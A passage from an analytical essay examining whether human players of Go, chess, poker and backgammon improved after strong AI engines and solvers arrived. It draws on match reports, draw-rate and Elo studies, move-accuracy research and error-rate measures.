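As a rough estimate, the same example suggests that the opening improvement is worth less than one point of territory. An improvement of 0.756 percentage points on each of 15 moves adds up to about 11 percentage points of winning chance, and one point of territory is worth 16. Professional games can be decided by half a point, so this gain is useful, but it is small compared with the remaining gap between professionals and the machines.

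All the middle-game results are also several years old. The Korean data end in March 2020, less than two and a half years after Leela Zero appeared, and Choi and colleagues' data end in 2019. Players may need longer to improve their middle-game judgement than to learn a new opening.

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), a study of professional games from 1980 to 2026, suggests that professional play did change beyond individual corners. It measures "strategic tension", which is how strongly the different parts of a position depend on one another. The measure is calculated as the spectral radius (the largest eigenvalue in absolute size) of a matrix of those dependencies. Since AI arrived, professionals have sustained higher strategic tension than their predecessors did, close to the level in games between superhuman engines.

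Memorized corner patterns alone would not easily explain this. But more tension does not necessarily mean better play. Tournaments that mixed different AI systems produced even higher tension than games between the best engines, apparently because the opponents were tactically mismatched. The study is evidence that style changed, but professionals may now reach complicated positions more often without handling them any better.

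### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, won two of three games against KataGo in Seoul, with a two-stone handicap in his favor in each game. The result gives some indication of how large the remaining gap between top players and AI is. Headlines such as PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* leave out the essential detail of the handicap.

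With this handicap, Black places two stones on the board before White moves. White also received only half a point of komi, compared with the usual 6.5 or 7.5. Morse puts the total advantage at about 18 or 18.5 points. Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo 4–1 in 2016 and Ke Jie lost 3–0 in 2017, both without a handicap.

Shin Jin-seo lost the first game on 17 July, resigning after 245 moves, as DoNews reported in *申真谞受让两子不敌KataGo，首局245手投子*. KataGo began with an unusual move, and he suspected that the program was trying to exploit him rather than play its best. According to Morse, he was too cautious at first, then overcompensated and started a fight in the centre that he could not win.

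Shin Jin-seo changed his approach for the second game on 19 July. The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), reports that he chose a very large joseki that would fill much of the board and leave KataGo less room to catch up. According to Morse, he played the sequence perfectly because he had memorised KataGo's answers. Memorisation helped him, but it was not enough for the whole game. KataGo recovered ground in the middle game, and Shin said afterwards that for a time he had thought he was losing. He won by 4.5 points after 299 moves. IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026) reports that he was the first professional to beat KataGo at two stones in an official game.

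The third game, on 21 July, was more comfortable. He avoided major fights and won by 11.5 points, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

If the handicap was worth 18.5 points, Shin Jin-seo gave back about 14 of them in the second game and 7 in the third. Morse doesn't believe that 7 points is the gap between the best human and the machine. A gap that small, close to a normal komi, would imply a close game on almost even terms. A player with a large lead can avoid the complicated fights in which the program is most dangerous, but in an even game he would often have to enter them.

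The conditions also favoured Shin Jin-seo. He had five hours for each game, plus extra time at the end, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns. The organisers had toned down the settings that make KataGo play more aggressively when it gives a handicap. On the other hand, a player who is well ahead may give up a few points for safety, so the points Shin conceded could overstate his mistakes.

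Most professionals do considerably worse at this handicap. Morse estimates that FineArt, another superhuman program, wins around 90% of its casual online games against professionals who start with two stones. The players may not be at their best in these games, which allow only a minute per move and have little at stake. Even so, the record suggests that professionals usually need more than two stones to have an even chance at that speed.

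No leading player from before 2016 ever faced KataGo under these conditions, so the match cannot show how much humans have improved. Morse says the sponsors hope to hold a match every year against the world's top player, which might show later progress, but they also plan to make KataGo stronger over time. They would learn more about human progress if they included at least one game each year against the 2026 version, with the same settings and handicap.

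## Did chess players improve if their ratings did not?

Ordinary tournament chess players probably became harder to beat after 2020, although their ratings hardly moved. They now draw more often than players with the same ratings used to, and stronger players have long drawn more often than weaker ones. It is much less certain that better engines caused the change. As in Go, the rules bar players from consulting a program during these games, so the evidence concerns the skill they retain without one.

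*Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) studied classical chess, in which each player has at least 90 minutes for the first 40 moves. About 24% of these games ended in draws from 2015 until early 2020, when Covid stopped most in-person play, and about 28% did after regular play resumed. The median rating meanwhile fell from 1951 to 1928, which alone should have made draws slightly less common.

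### Why a shared gain leaves ratings unchanged

An Elo rating changes after each game by K × (S − E), where S is the player's actual score and E is her expected score, which depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings. Suppose a player rated 1800 regularly plays one rated 1600, which gives her an expected score of 0.76. If both players improve by 100 points' worth of skill, the gap between them is still 200 points. She still averages 0.76 per game, so S − E averages zero and both ratings stay about the same.

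If only the stronger player improved, she would score about 0.85 per game, like someone rated 300 points above her opponent. With K at 20, she would gain 20 × (0.85 − 0.76), or about 1.8 points per game, until her rating caught up with her play. A player's rating therefore rises when she improves more than her opponents do.

When both players have the same K, one gains exactly as many points as the other loses, so no amount of study could raise the average rating in a closed group with a single K. In real rating lists, newcomers bring points in, retiring players take points out, and K varies, so the average can drift for reasons unrelated to skill.

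A change in how someone plays can show up in their draw rate but not in their rating. Suppose that, out of every 100 games, two of a player's former wins and two of her former losses become draws. She loses one point in total on the wins and gains one on the losses, so her score and rating stay the same.

The draw rate does depend on the level of play, however. Before the pandemic, two players rated 1700 drew about 27% of their games against each other, two rated 2000 about 30%, and two rated 2300 about 40%. If everyone improved, more games should have ended in draws even with unchanged ratings. Go games almost never end in draws, which is one reason Go researchers had to score the moves instead.

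### More draws between the same players

Ben-Moshe and Genesove took their games from Chess-Results, a public database of tournament results. They kept 3.92 million classical games between players rated at least 1500, leaving out team and league events. They compared games played from March 2015 to February 2020 with games played from September 2021 to November 2023. They excluded the months in between because few people were playing, and those who did were an unusual group.

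A rise in draws could have come from different people playing after the pandemic, or from tournaments pairing players differently. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with increasingly narrow sets of games.

| Games compared | Draws before | Draws after | Rise after allowing for ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All games | 23.6% | 27.7% | 4.0 points |
| Both players active in both periods | 25.2% | 29.0% | 3.6 points |
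| Same two players met in both periods | 29.1% | 33.7% | 4.0 points |
| Same two players with the same colours | 29.7% | 34.4% | 4.1 points |

The last row, which covers about 165,000 games, is the most persuasive because it compares games in which the same person played White against the same opponent before and after the pandemic. But pairs who meet again years later are a select group, and they may differ from players who gave up chess.

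Part of the rise might have happened anyway. At fixed ratings, the draw rate was already rising before the pandemic, by about 0.2 percentage points a year in all games and 0.4 among repeated pairs. The midpoints of the two periods are about five years apart, so if that trend had continued, it would account for roughly one point of the rise in all games and two among repeated pairs. The rest of the rise was too abrupt to be a continuation of that trend, and it lasted. From October 2020 onward, 36 of 38 months had a higher draw rate than any month before the pandemic.

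The change also seems to have affected players broadly. If only some had improved, they would have pulled ahead of others who started at the same level. Ben-Moshe and Genesove followed players over three-year spans, some entirely before the pandemic and some crossing it. They divided the players into fifths by starting rank, and in every fifth the expected later rank differed by no more than 0.2 percentile points between the two kinds of span. Players who started at the same rank also ended up no further apart than usual. This is consistent with widespread use of better engines, but also with anything else that affected nearly everyone.

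### What a rating of 1700 came to mean

To express the change in rating points, Ben-Moshe and Genesove looked for the pre-pandemic players whose results matched those of players after it. They assumed that a straight line could convert a later rating, R, into its earlier equivalent, and chose the line that best reproduced the later draw rates:

f(R) = 559.9 + 0.792R

For a player rated 1700, this gives 559.9 + 1,346.4, or about 1906. So after the pandemic, players rated 1700 drew with one another about as often as players rated 1906 had before it.

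| Rating after the pandemic | Earlier equivalent | Difference | Position among pre-pandemic players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 1906 | 206 | 33rd percentile → 63rd |
| 2000 | 2144 | 144 | 75th percentile → 88th |
| 2300 | 2382 | 82 | 96th percentile → 98th |

The last column gives the percentile of each rating and its equivalent in the earlier population. Nobody climbed from the 33rd percentile to the 63rd, because the other players were improving too.

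The line implies larger gains for weaker players because its slope is 0.792. The slope would be 1 if everyone had gained the same amount. The difference between the equivalent and the rating R is 559.9 − 0.208R, so it shrinks by about 21 points for every 100 points of rating.

The same line, fitted only to draws, also explains more than 90% of the change in White's wins and in Black's wins. This is only partly independent evidence, because the three shares must add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the estimated gain at a rating of 2000 ranges from 128 points, when every combination of ratings counts equally, to 179, when only games between equally rated players count.

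The larger gain for weaker players is the least certain part of the result. Draws between players rated 1700 rose by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 4.8 between players rated 2300. The smaller rise converts into more rating points because the draw rate hardly varies with rating at the lower level. Before the pandemic, it went from about 27% at 1700 to 29% at 1900, so a rise of two percentage points counts as a gain of 200 rating points. Between 2200 and 2300 it went from 35% to 40%, so the same rise counts as a gain of only 40.

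Suppose nobody had improved, but players at every level had become slightly more willing to accept draws, raising the draw rate by two percentage points everywhere. The conversion would show a gain of about 200 rating points at 1700 and about 40 near 2300. Greater caution could therefore look like a large improvement among weaker players. The data contain results but no moves, so we cannot use them to tell caution from improvement.

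### Was it Stockfish 12?

Ben-Moshe and Genesove suggest that a better engine caused the change. In September 2020, almost three years after AlphaZero's games against Stockfish, the developers released Stockfish 12, the first official version to evaluate positions with a neural network. It was free and ran on an ordinary laptop. According to reports at the time, it was about 130 Elo points stronger than the previous version, on a rating scale for games between engines. Lichess and Chess.com adopted the new technology within a few months, so players had had access to it for nearly a year when regular tournaments resumed.

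Engines had been far stronger than people for years by then, so it isn't obvious why a still stronger one would help. Ben-Moshe and Genesove's explanation is that players trusted it more. Players had sometimes doubted the older engines, especially in closed or strategic positions, where the pawns are locked and plans matter more than immediate tactics. Once they could take the recommended move as best, they could spend their time understanding it.

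That is plausible for serious players preparing openings, but it is harder to see why it would help someone rated 1700 most, because such a player loses mainly through mistakes that any engine from the previous 20 years could have detected.

Earlier releases also count against the trust explanation. Stockfish 9, 10 and 11 appeared between February 2018 and January 2020, with reported gains of about 45, 50 and 50 points. Together they improved the engine about as much as Stockfish 12 did, yet the draw rate stayed almost flat. Players had also had access to neural-network evaluation since 2018, through the open-source engine Leela. The explanation is still consistent with both facts if what mattered was having a neural network in the engine that most people already used.

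The timing of the draws is limited evidence that chess players improved by studying with the new engine. The draw rate reached a new high in November 2020, two months after the engine's release. Professional Go players improved gradually after 2017, so two months is very quick for chess players to have studied with a new engine and improved. However, few games took place that autumn and the players were not typical, so a single month shouldn't count for much either way.

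Ben-Moshe and Genesove consider several other explanations:

- **Rustiness or caution on returning to the board.** This should have worn off, but the draw rate showed no sign of falling back by late 2023.
- **New rules.** They found no change to the rules on draws at the right time. Some elite events adopted formats to discourage draws, which would have pushed the other way.
- **Different players.** The repeated pairings make this unlikely as the whole explanation, although the returning players are a selected group.
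- **Lasting changes in behaviour.** The long break or the move to online play may have changed how people prepared, which openings they chose or how much risk they took. The data cannot rule this out.

The most serious rival explanation is that players changed their behaviour during the pandemic. People who could not attend tournaments could still play and study online, and the extra practice might have made them better whether or not Stockfish had improved. Ben-Moshe and Genesove had no information about moves, openings, preparation or engine use. They say the timing is consistent with their explanation but do not treat the release of Stockfish 12 as a test of it. The evidence supports a real change in how often players of a given rating draw, and probably some improvement in skill, but it only weakly supports Stockfish 12 as the cause.

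### Ratings that had already gone wrong

On 1 March 2024, FIDE raised the ratings of everyone below 2000. According to FIDE, the increase was

0.40 × (2000 − rating)

The federation's rating adjustment gave 120 points overnight to a player rated 1700 and 240 to one rated 1400, but none to players at 2000 or above. The federation also raised the lowest possible rating from 1000 to 1400. Anyone who compares ratings from before and after the adjustment without correcting for it will mistake the added points for better play. The adjustment does not affect Ben-Moshe and Genesove's results, because their data end in November 2023.

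FIDE made the changes to counter rating deflation, in which the same rating comes to represent a higher level of play. Jeff Sonas, the statistician who proposed most of them, describes that aim in *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (Sonas, 2024). *FIDE Mathematician Proposes Changes To Improve Rating Accuracy* reports his finding that players rated from 1000 to 2400 differed in strength by only about 1,000 points, not 1,400. Ken Regan, an expert on detecting cheating in chess, says in Krunic's *Interview with Ken Regan* (2024) that FIDE ratings below 2000 were already wrong before the pandemic.

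Young players are one likely source of rating deflation. *Chess databases as a research vehicle in psychology* points out that better study materials may produce more underrated young players, who take points from older ones. A junior might enter the list at 1500 and soon play at 1800 strength. An established player whose rating and strength are both 1800 should score 0.5 against him, but the formula gives her an expected score of 0.85. With K at 20, she loses an average of 7 points per game without playing any worse. If this happens often enough, 1800-strength players end up with ratings of 1750 or 1700.

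The results that Ben-Moshe and Genesove collected fit Sonas's diagnosis. When two players' ratings average 2000 and differ by 200 points, the formula predicts that the higher-rated player will score 0.76 per game. That player scored about 0.70 before the pandemic and about 0.67 afterwards. Ratings were already too spread out before the pandemic, and the problem then got worse.

Deflation can explain only part of the rise in draws. If established players had kept the same skill while losing points to juniors, players with a given rating would be stronger than their predecessors and would draw more. But deflation changes only ratings, so it would not make the same two players draw with each other more often. Repeated pairs drew 33.7% of their games after the pandemic, up from 29.1%, while their average rating stayed almost the same. Deflation may still have made the gains of players below 2000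 look larger than they were.

FIDE's adjustment and the conversion formula both add more points at lower ratings, but they serve different purposes. At 1700, FIDE added 120 points and the conversion adds 206, while at 2000, FIDE added none and the conversion adds 144. FIDE wanted to restore the spacing between players, so it could leave ratings above 2000 unchanged. That choice does not show whether those players had improved, because adding the same number of points to every rating would not change any predicted score.

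### What the moves show

Studies of move quality avoid these difficulties because they compare players with an engine instead of with each other. But the studies that cover long periods are of elite players, so they don't directly measure whether someone rated 1700 improved.

Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), in *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run*, compared moves from more than 24,000 professional games with the choices of the chess engine Stockfish 8. The games contain over 1.6 million moves by world champions and their opponents between 1890 and 2014, according to *Better than our predecessors* (2020), a summary from Sunde's university, LMU Munich. The researchers left out well-known opening and endgame moves, which players often know by heart.

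Chess performance improved steadily through the twentieth century, and Nautilus' *Scientists Analyzed 24,000 Chess Matches to Understand Cognition* (2020) quotes the researchers as finding "a steepening of the performance increase during the 1990s". There were no useful chess computers for most of that century, so players must have had other ways to improve. In professional Go, by contrast, opening play barely improved between 1950 and 2016. A rise in chess performance after a new engine appears is therefore harder to interpret than a similar rise in Go, because we would expect some improvement in chess even without the engine.

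Strittmatter and colleagues also asked who was improving. If a new tool helped everyone playing at the time, performance should rise at all ages in the same years, which is called a period effect. If later generations played better at every age than earlier ones, that would be a cohort effect. The long-run shift towards better play at younger ages looked like a cohort effect. The researchers suggest that younger generations had more experience, possibly because digital technology changed how they trained. Medical Xpress (2020) notes that professionals also play many more games than they did a century ago. Computers may have contributed to that too, but more games against people would help even without an engine.

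The main evidence for the later period comes from the psychologists Merim Bilalić and Nemanja Vaci, whose results changed as their study grew. In the conference abstract *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters* (Bilalić and Vaci, 2024), they analysed 2.8 million decisions by elite players and reported two periods of substantial improvement, one with personal computers and the internet in the late 1990s and one with neural-network engines in the late 2010s. They also reported that adults gained more from the new engines, while young players gained more from the earlier change.

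The full paper, *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024), expanded the analysis to 11.6 million decisions and found no sign that neural-network engines had improved the best players' moves, "at least, not yet". These results contradict the earlier claim of a second period of improvement, which the paper's introduction still repeats.

The expanded study covers 1985 to 2021. For each year, the researchers took the 20 highest-rated players overall, the 20 highest-rated under age 20, and the 20 highest-rated over 65. They used Stockfish 16 to score both sides' moves from move 11 to move 60 in these players' tournament games. They then fitted several models of how each group's scores changed over time, such as a straight line, a sudden jump, or a jump followed by a new trend, and checked which best predicted data they had held back.

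| Group | Sudden change in move quality | Longer trend |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 overall | None in accuracy | Level until the mid-1990s, rising until the early 2010s, then flat |
| Top 20 juniors | Around 1999 | Rising before and after the jump, until the early 2010s |
| Top 20 seniors | Mid-2010s | Uneven before the jump, then rising |

The seniors' jump came before the new engines, and it may only reflect better data, since few seniors had played much in earlier years. The juniors' jump is the clearest of the three. Juniors were young enough to learn the game with the new tools, and they had more room to improve than the world's best players. The best players began to improve at about the time home engines became good enough to train with. The chess computers of the 1980s had been too weak to challenge them.

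Among the top 20 players, accuracy of play was also strongly correlated with the rating of the best available engine (0.75, where 1 is a perfect correlation). But almost any two things that rose between 1985 and 2021 would be correlated. The number of games in databases would probably correlate with accuracy just as strongly.

The two research groups agree that elite chess improved over the long run, that something changed in the 1990s and that young players gained most from it, but they disagree about how much play improved. From the mid-1990s to 2010, the share of moves matching the engine's first choice rose by more than 8% in Strittmatter and colleagues' data, but by only around 2% among Bilalić and colleagues' top 20. One possible reason is that Strittmatter and colleagues followed only world champions and their opponents, while Bilalić and colleagues included all the leading players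 each year.

Bilalić and colleagues even found that move quality fell in 2020 and 2021 among the top players and the juniors, just as neural-network engines were becoming common. They suggest that faster time limits or the strain of playing tournaments from home may have caused the decline. Neither has much to do with engines, and such changes could easily hide a modest benefit from engines in a study that ends in 2021.

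A more basic problem is that accuracy depends on the positions players choose. Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, called AlphaZero his "hero" in 2019 and began to sacrifice pieces or pawns more often for long-term activity. He went unbeaten in 125 games between July 2018 and October 2020, yet his accuracy stayed below its early-2010s level. A player who steers towards difficult positions may score lower on accuracy while giving his opponent even harder problems to solve. The study also left out the first ten moves, so it would miss any improvement there. Opening preparation at this level often runs well past move 10, so some of the moves the study counted probably came from memory.

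These results do not contradict the rise in draws among ordinary players, because a large gain in the middle of the rating list and none at the top could both be real. On Ben-Moshe and Genesove's line, the gain shrinks as ratings rise and would reach zero at about 2690, close to the level of the world's leading players. Extending the line that far is speculative, since they fitted it only to games with average ratings between 1700 and 2300. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that the best players had little to gain from neural-network engines because earlier engines were already well beyond their level.

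None of the three studies can separate the effect of engines from the effects of other changes that happened at the same time. In the 1990s, players got home computers, large databases of games and opponents on the internet at about the same time as strong engines. In 2020, they got a better engine and tournaments stopped within the same six months. Bilalić and colleagues say that the ideal evidence would resemble the comparison with conscripted Go professionals. It would be simpler to score the moves of players rated 1700 to 2300 in games from before and after the pandemic. If those players really gained 80 to 200 points, they should make noticeably fewer mistakes. If they only became more cautious, the extra draws should come from quieter openings and earlier agreements to draw.

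## What did solvers do to poker and backgammon?

Solvers changed how professional poker players study, and strong programs changed which moves backgammon experts play. Whether players got better is harder to establish than in Go. Poker professionals describe a large change, but their testimony can't show how much their play improved. Backgammon has an excellent measure of skill, but no published study appears to have used it to compare players before and after strong programs arrived.

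### What a poker solver computes

The earlier example of a last-round bet, worked out in full, shows what a solver looks for. The pot again holds 100 chips. Ann has either a hand that is sure to win or one that is sure to lose, and Ben, whose hand lies in between, can't tell which. Ann can check or bet 100. If she checks, they show their cards. If she bets, Ben can call or fold.

Let *q* be the share of Ann's bets that are bluffs. When Ben calls a bluff he wins 200, the pot plus her bet, and when he calls a winning hand he loses 100. Calling and folding are equally good for him when

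200*q* − 100(1 − *q*) = 0, so *q* = 1/3

Now let *c* be the share of bets that Ben calls. Ann's bluff wins the 100 in the pot when he folds and loses her 100 when he calls. Bluffing and giving up are equally good for her when

100(1 − *c*) − 100*c* = 0, so *c* = 1/2

A third of Ann's betting range, the set of hands she bets with, should therefore be bluffs, and Ben should call half the time. If he called 60% of her bets, each bluff would lose her 20 chips on average, so she would stop bluffing. If he called only 40%, each bluff would win her 20 on average, so she would bluff with every losing hand. The proportions depend on the size of the bet. If Ann bet 50 instead, a quarter of her bets should be bluffs and Ben should call two-thirds of them.

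Two players are in a Nash equilibrium when neither can do better by changing strategy alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite competitive game has at least one such equilibrium. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown in 1944 that the best strategy in a simplified poker game requires bluffing.

Playing the equilibrium protects Ann, but it doesn't earn her more when Ben makes mistakes. Suppose she gets winning and losing hands equally often. If she bets all her winners and half her losers, she averages 75 chips per hand whether Ben always calls or always folds. If she knew that he always called, she could stop bluffing and make 100. But if Ben noticed and began folding to every bet, she would make only 50.

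In Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, each player has two private cards, with 1,326 possible combinations. Up to five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. A solver has to balance bets, calls and folds across all these hands at once, and each round affects the next. The user normally specifies which hands each player might hold and which bet sizes to consider, so the answer is only as good as those assumptions.

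### From research programs to study tools

In 2015, computer scientists announced a program that played two-player hold'em with limited bet sizes almost perfectly. Programs that beat professionals at no-limit hold'em followed in 2017 and 2019. According to Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don’t Always Use It*, a flurry of commercial solvers came next, and within a few years any professional could buy one for a few hundred dollars. Some players probably had them earlier. Liv Boeree, a World Series of Poker champion who retired in 2019, says the game went from "fuzzy art to a hard science".

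Professionals memorise a solver's recommendations for simple, common situations. Rare and complicated situations are too numerous to memorise, so players look for general lessons in how the solver handles them. They also learn to recognise when an opponent strays from the equilibrium and how to take advantage. Igor Kurganov, another former professional, points out that anyone who adjusts to an opponent's mistake becomes exploitable in turn, as Ann does when she stops bluffing. Some teachers therefore recommend starting a tournament close to the solver's strategy and departing from it only after watching the other players.

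Solvers also overturned some common beliefs. Players used to regard the "donk bet" as a sign of an amateur. A player makes this bet by opening the betting in a new round after only calling in the round before. Programs use it successfully, and they also play a wider variety of hands than human experts did. Hand histories, the records of bets and cards that online players collect, could show how often professionals adopted these ideas, but a change in style would not by itself show that they played better.

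Scientific American's account relies on testimony for its evidence about skill. Boeree says that anyone who played the best for high stakes without using a solver would "get eaten alive", and that most players who rejected solvers "got left behind". She was well placed to see this, but self-selection may explain part of the difference, because the most hard-working or mathematically able players may have been the most likely to adopt solvers.

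Online poker sites generally forbid players to consult a solver during a hand, much as chess and Go organisers forbid engines. When players obey, their results reflect the skill they have retained. But a solver is easy to consult at home, so recent online records may include some assisted play.

### Why winnings are slow to reveal skill

The best large study of poker results covers October 2009 to September 2010, before players could buy modern solvers. *Beyond Chance?* (Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2014) analysed 456 million observations, each of one player in one hand. It measured winnings in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that set the stakes, and left out the site's commission.

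Researchers ranked poker players who had played at least 1,000 hands in the first six months. Over the next six months, the top tenth won 5.1 big blinds per 100 hands, while the bottom tenth lost 5.9. Skill clearly mattered, and in the researchers' simulations it outweighed luck after about 1,500 hands. But an individual's ranking in the first six months was a poor guide to their ranking in the next six, with a correlation of only about 0.1.

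Detecting an improvement takes far longer than telling good players from bad. *Poker as a Domain of Expertise* (Palomäki, Laakasuo and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the effect of luck with a simulation of 900 equally skilled players, each expected to win 3 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard deviation of 80. After 200,000 hands at one euro per big blind, each player's expected profit was about €6,000, but the luckiest had won more than €15,000 and the unluckiest had lost €5,000.

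If studying with a solver raised such a player's win rate from 3 to 5, the player would need about 1.2 million hands before studying and another 1.2 million afterwards to distinguish the gain from luck at the usual 95% level. The busiest of the 600,000 players in the 2009–10 data took part in about 765,000 hands that year.

Researchers could pool thousands of players to reduce the noise, but winnings, like Elo ratings, would not show an improvement that everyone shared. Comparing win rates at different stakes doesn't solve this, because the opponents differ too. Potter van Loon and colleagues cite Siler, who found that players' performance differed less at higher stakes. A small win rate there may reflect strong opponents.

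Scoring the decisions, as researchers do in Go and chess, would be better, but it is difficult in poker. Billings and Kan explain in *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions* that a poker situation generally has no single best move. If Ann bluffs a third of the time, Ben does equally well by calling or folding, so any mistake he makes is in how often he calls rather than in a single call.

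Judging players as though all the cards were face up doesn't work either. Billings and Kan describe a player with an ace and a king who pairs his king and sensibly bets on the last round. His opponent has just completed the best possible hand, so a judge who could see both hands would call the bet a mistake. Their method, designed for two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes, compares each decision with a reasonable standard way of betting, which removes much of the luck. A solver could supply a better standard today, but players who deliberately depart from equilibrium to exploit a weak opponent would still score lower.

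### When weaker players leave

The average skill of a group of poker players can rise without anyone improving if the weakest players leave. Suppose six people play together regularly. Four are equally good and win 5 big blinds per 100 hands each, and the other two lose 10 each. If the two losing players quit, the remaining four win nothing on average, and it would seem to each of them that the others had been studying, although they all play as they did before.

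Something like this could easily happen in real games. Of the 36,570 regular players that Potter van Loon and colleagues ranked, only 20,632 appeared in the records for the next six months. Some of the others may have changed stakes or played hands that the records missed, but the researchers note that losses can force people to stop. Those who played fewer than 100 hands in the second period lost an average of 80 big blinds per 100 hands, compared with fewer than 5 for everyone else.

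Boeree's remark about players who got left behind fits this pattern as well as it fits learning. If those players quit, solver users would make up more of the professional field even if none of them had improved. New players have the opposite effect, and Boeree says poker has boomed since Covid, with record attendance at the World Series. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by following the same people over time, as the studies of Go professionals and repeated chess pairings did.

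Backgammon players also have reason to leave. Masayuki Mochizuki, whom Air Mail's *Digital Demi Gods of Dice* calls the best player in the world, says that software "kills action". Overconfident players used to bet against experts at $100 a point, but now a program can show them how badly they play. Professionals who once lived off such games now make their money by teaching.

### How TD-Gammon changed the opening

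Backgammon players roll dice to race their checkers around a board. A player who lands on a single opposing checker "hits" it and sends it back to the start. Two or more checkers together are safe and block the opponent. A game is worth one or more points, depending on how it ends and whether the players have raised the stakes.

For about 30 years, nearly all backgammon experts used the 1 in an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 to "slot". They put a lone checker on a valuable point, hoping to make it safe on the next turn, though the opponent had a good chance of hitting it first. In 1992 the former world champion Bill Robertie published an analysis by TD-Gammon, IBM's self-taught program, which favoured a "split" instead, moving one of the two rearmost checkers forward one step.

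*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that a few top players then tried the split and had some notable tournament successes, and others copied them. By 1995 almost everyone split, and slotting had virtually disappeared from tournaments. Most of these players had never used TD-Gammon, which IBM released to the public only that year. They could learn from a result in a magazine because it was a simple rule for a situation that comes up all the time.

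The analysis was a "rollout", in which a program plays a position to the end thousands of times with different dice rolls and compares the average results of each move. Players also learned broader lessons from rollouts. In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the world's highest-rated player, made a move that three expert commentators approved of. TD-Gammon's rollout showed that another move was better by nearly a tenth of a point. Experts concluded that they had undervalued a particular defensive position, a lesson they could apply in games that looked quite different.

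A change in expert opinion isn't necessarily an improvement, because the program may be wrong. About ten years after Robertie's article, a stronger program, Snowie 4, chose the slot with an opening 2-1 in almost every situation. Silver's *Snowie 4* reports that a friend of his named the program the "Mad Slotter" and expected it to bring back the style of the 1980s. Silver was a newcomer describing first impressions, and in one position he found that Snowie's own rollout showed its instant choice to be a serious mistake. Still, the disagreement between programs makes it hard to know how much players gained by giving up the slot with that roll.

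Some players studied the programs much more closely. The Gammon Press' *A Short History of Modern Backgammon* (2016) reports that Jerry Grandell studied the style of the program Jellyfish so diligently that people called him "Jerryfish". He won the world championship in 1997. But he had already finished second in 1987, before any of these programs existed, so his title is weak evidence that he won because of Jellyfish.

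### Can error rates compare old and new players?

Luck makes skill hard to measure in backgammon, as it does in poker. Bower (2001), in *Quantifying Backgammon Skill*, calculates that a player with a 55% chance of winning each match would need to play around 400 matches to show that advantage at the 95% confidence level. In 1997 Jellyfish played 300 games against each of two leading professionals. It beat one by 58 points and lost to the other by 58, and luck could easily explain both results.

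Unlike poker, backgammon has no hidden cards, so a program can estimate the value of every legal move. It adds up the points a player's choices lose and divides by the number of moves. If someone makes two errors in 100 moves, losing 0.100 and 0.075 points, the average loss is 0.00175 points per move. This average mostly excludes the luck of the dice, because the program rates how well the player used each roll.

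Bower's figures show where players stood in 2001, about a decade after TD-Gammon appeared. The program Snowie judged all the matches.

| Player | Matches | Average loss per move, in thousandths of a point |
|---|---|---|
| Jellyfish | 81 | 1.50 |
| 17 leading human players | 327 | 3.93 |
| Bower himself | 81 | 5.04 |

The measured gap between Jellyfish and the humans may be somewhat overstated. Programs tend to play alike, so Snowie probably underestimated Jellyfish's errors. People also sometimes choose a technically inferior move because they expect the opponent to respond badly.

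Today's standard program is eXtreme Gammon. According to the encyclopaedia article *eXtreme Gammon*, its Performance Rating is the average loss per decision multiplied by 500, leaving out obvious decisions. A player who loses an average of 0.01 points per decision therefore has a rating of 5, on the border between "expert" and "world class". This rating can't be compared directly with Bower's figures, because programs count decisions differently and a change of software could be mistaken for a change in skill. GNU Backgammon's *Overall rating* reports that the program's error rates average 1.4 times Snowie 4's across about 300 matches.

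A fair comparison would use one modern program to score matches from both eras. *Match Equities* describes a source for such matches, Hal Heinrich's database of more than 1,000, most with at least one top player.

Judging players' moves requires a recent program, because an older one could count correct moves as errors. Walter Trice began his book *Backgammon Boot Camp* in 2001 using Snowie 3, and Fortuitous Press' errata for the book list 26 positions in which eXtreme Gammon 2 contradicts the printed answer. Fifteen of them involve "backgames", a defensive strategy that earlier programs handled badly.

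Error rates also depend on which matches are compared. Tournament attendance fell by 30% to 40% from its 1990s level after the poker boom began in 2003, according to The Gammon Press, and many backgammon players took up poker. Pack (2013) writes in *Petko Kostadinov vs. Lars Trabolt* that the world championship no longer usually attracts most of the best players, so its matches may not be a good series to compare. Air Mail reports that some elite tournaments now also award points for playing well by the program's standard. Players in those events have less reason to choose an inferior move to trick an opponent, so their error rates could fall without any gain in skill.

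The most useful comparison would follow the same players over time. Paul Magriel and Nack Ballard were leading players by the early 1980s, and both were among the 17 in Bower's 2001 average. If enough of their early matches survive, eXtreme Gammon could score their play before and after TD-Gammon. This would rule out the departure of weaker players as an explanation for any improvement, though age and experience would still complicate the result.

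## Did AI narrow or widen the gap between strong and weak players?

Researchers have found evidence of both narrowing and widening. In the 1970s and 1980s, home chess computers helped weaker tournament players more than stronger ones. On the chess site Lichess, where players can choose to have an engine analyse their finished games, stronger players appear to benefit more from the analysis, though much of that difference may come from who chooses to use it. Both findings concern the skill players retain when they play without AI help.

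### Chess computers in the West and the Soviet Union

The first commercial chess computer, the Chess Challenger, went on sale in the West in 1977. Soviet players had to wait until about 1989, because no Soviet company made a competitive machine and a Western trade embargo kept out devices with microchips. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used this delay to estimate how much the machines helped. They studied about 20,000 players from Western Europe and the Soviet Union, who played more than 500,000 tournament games between 1970 and 2000.

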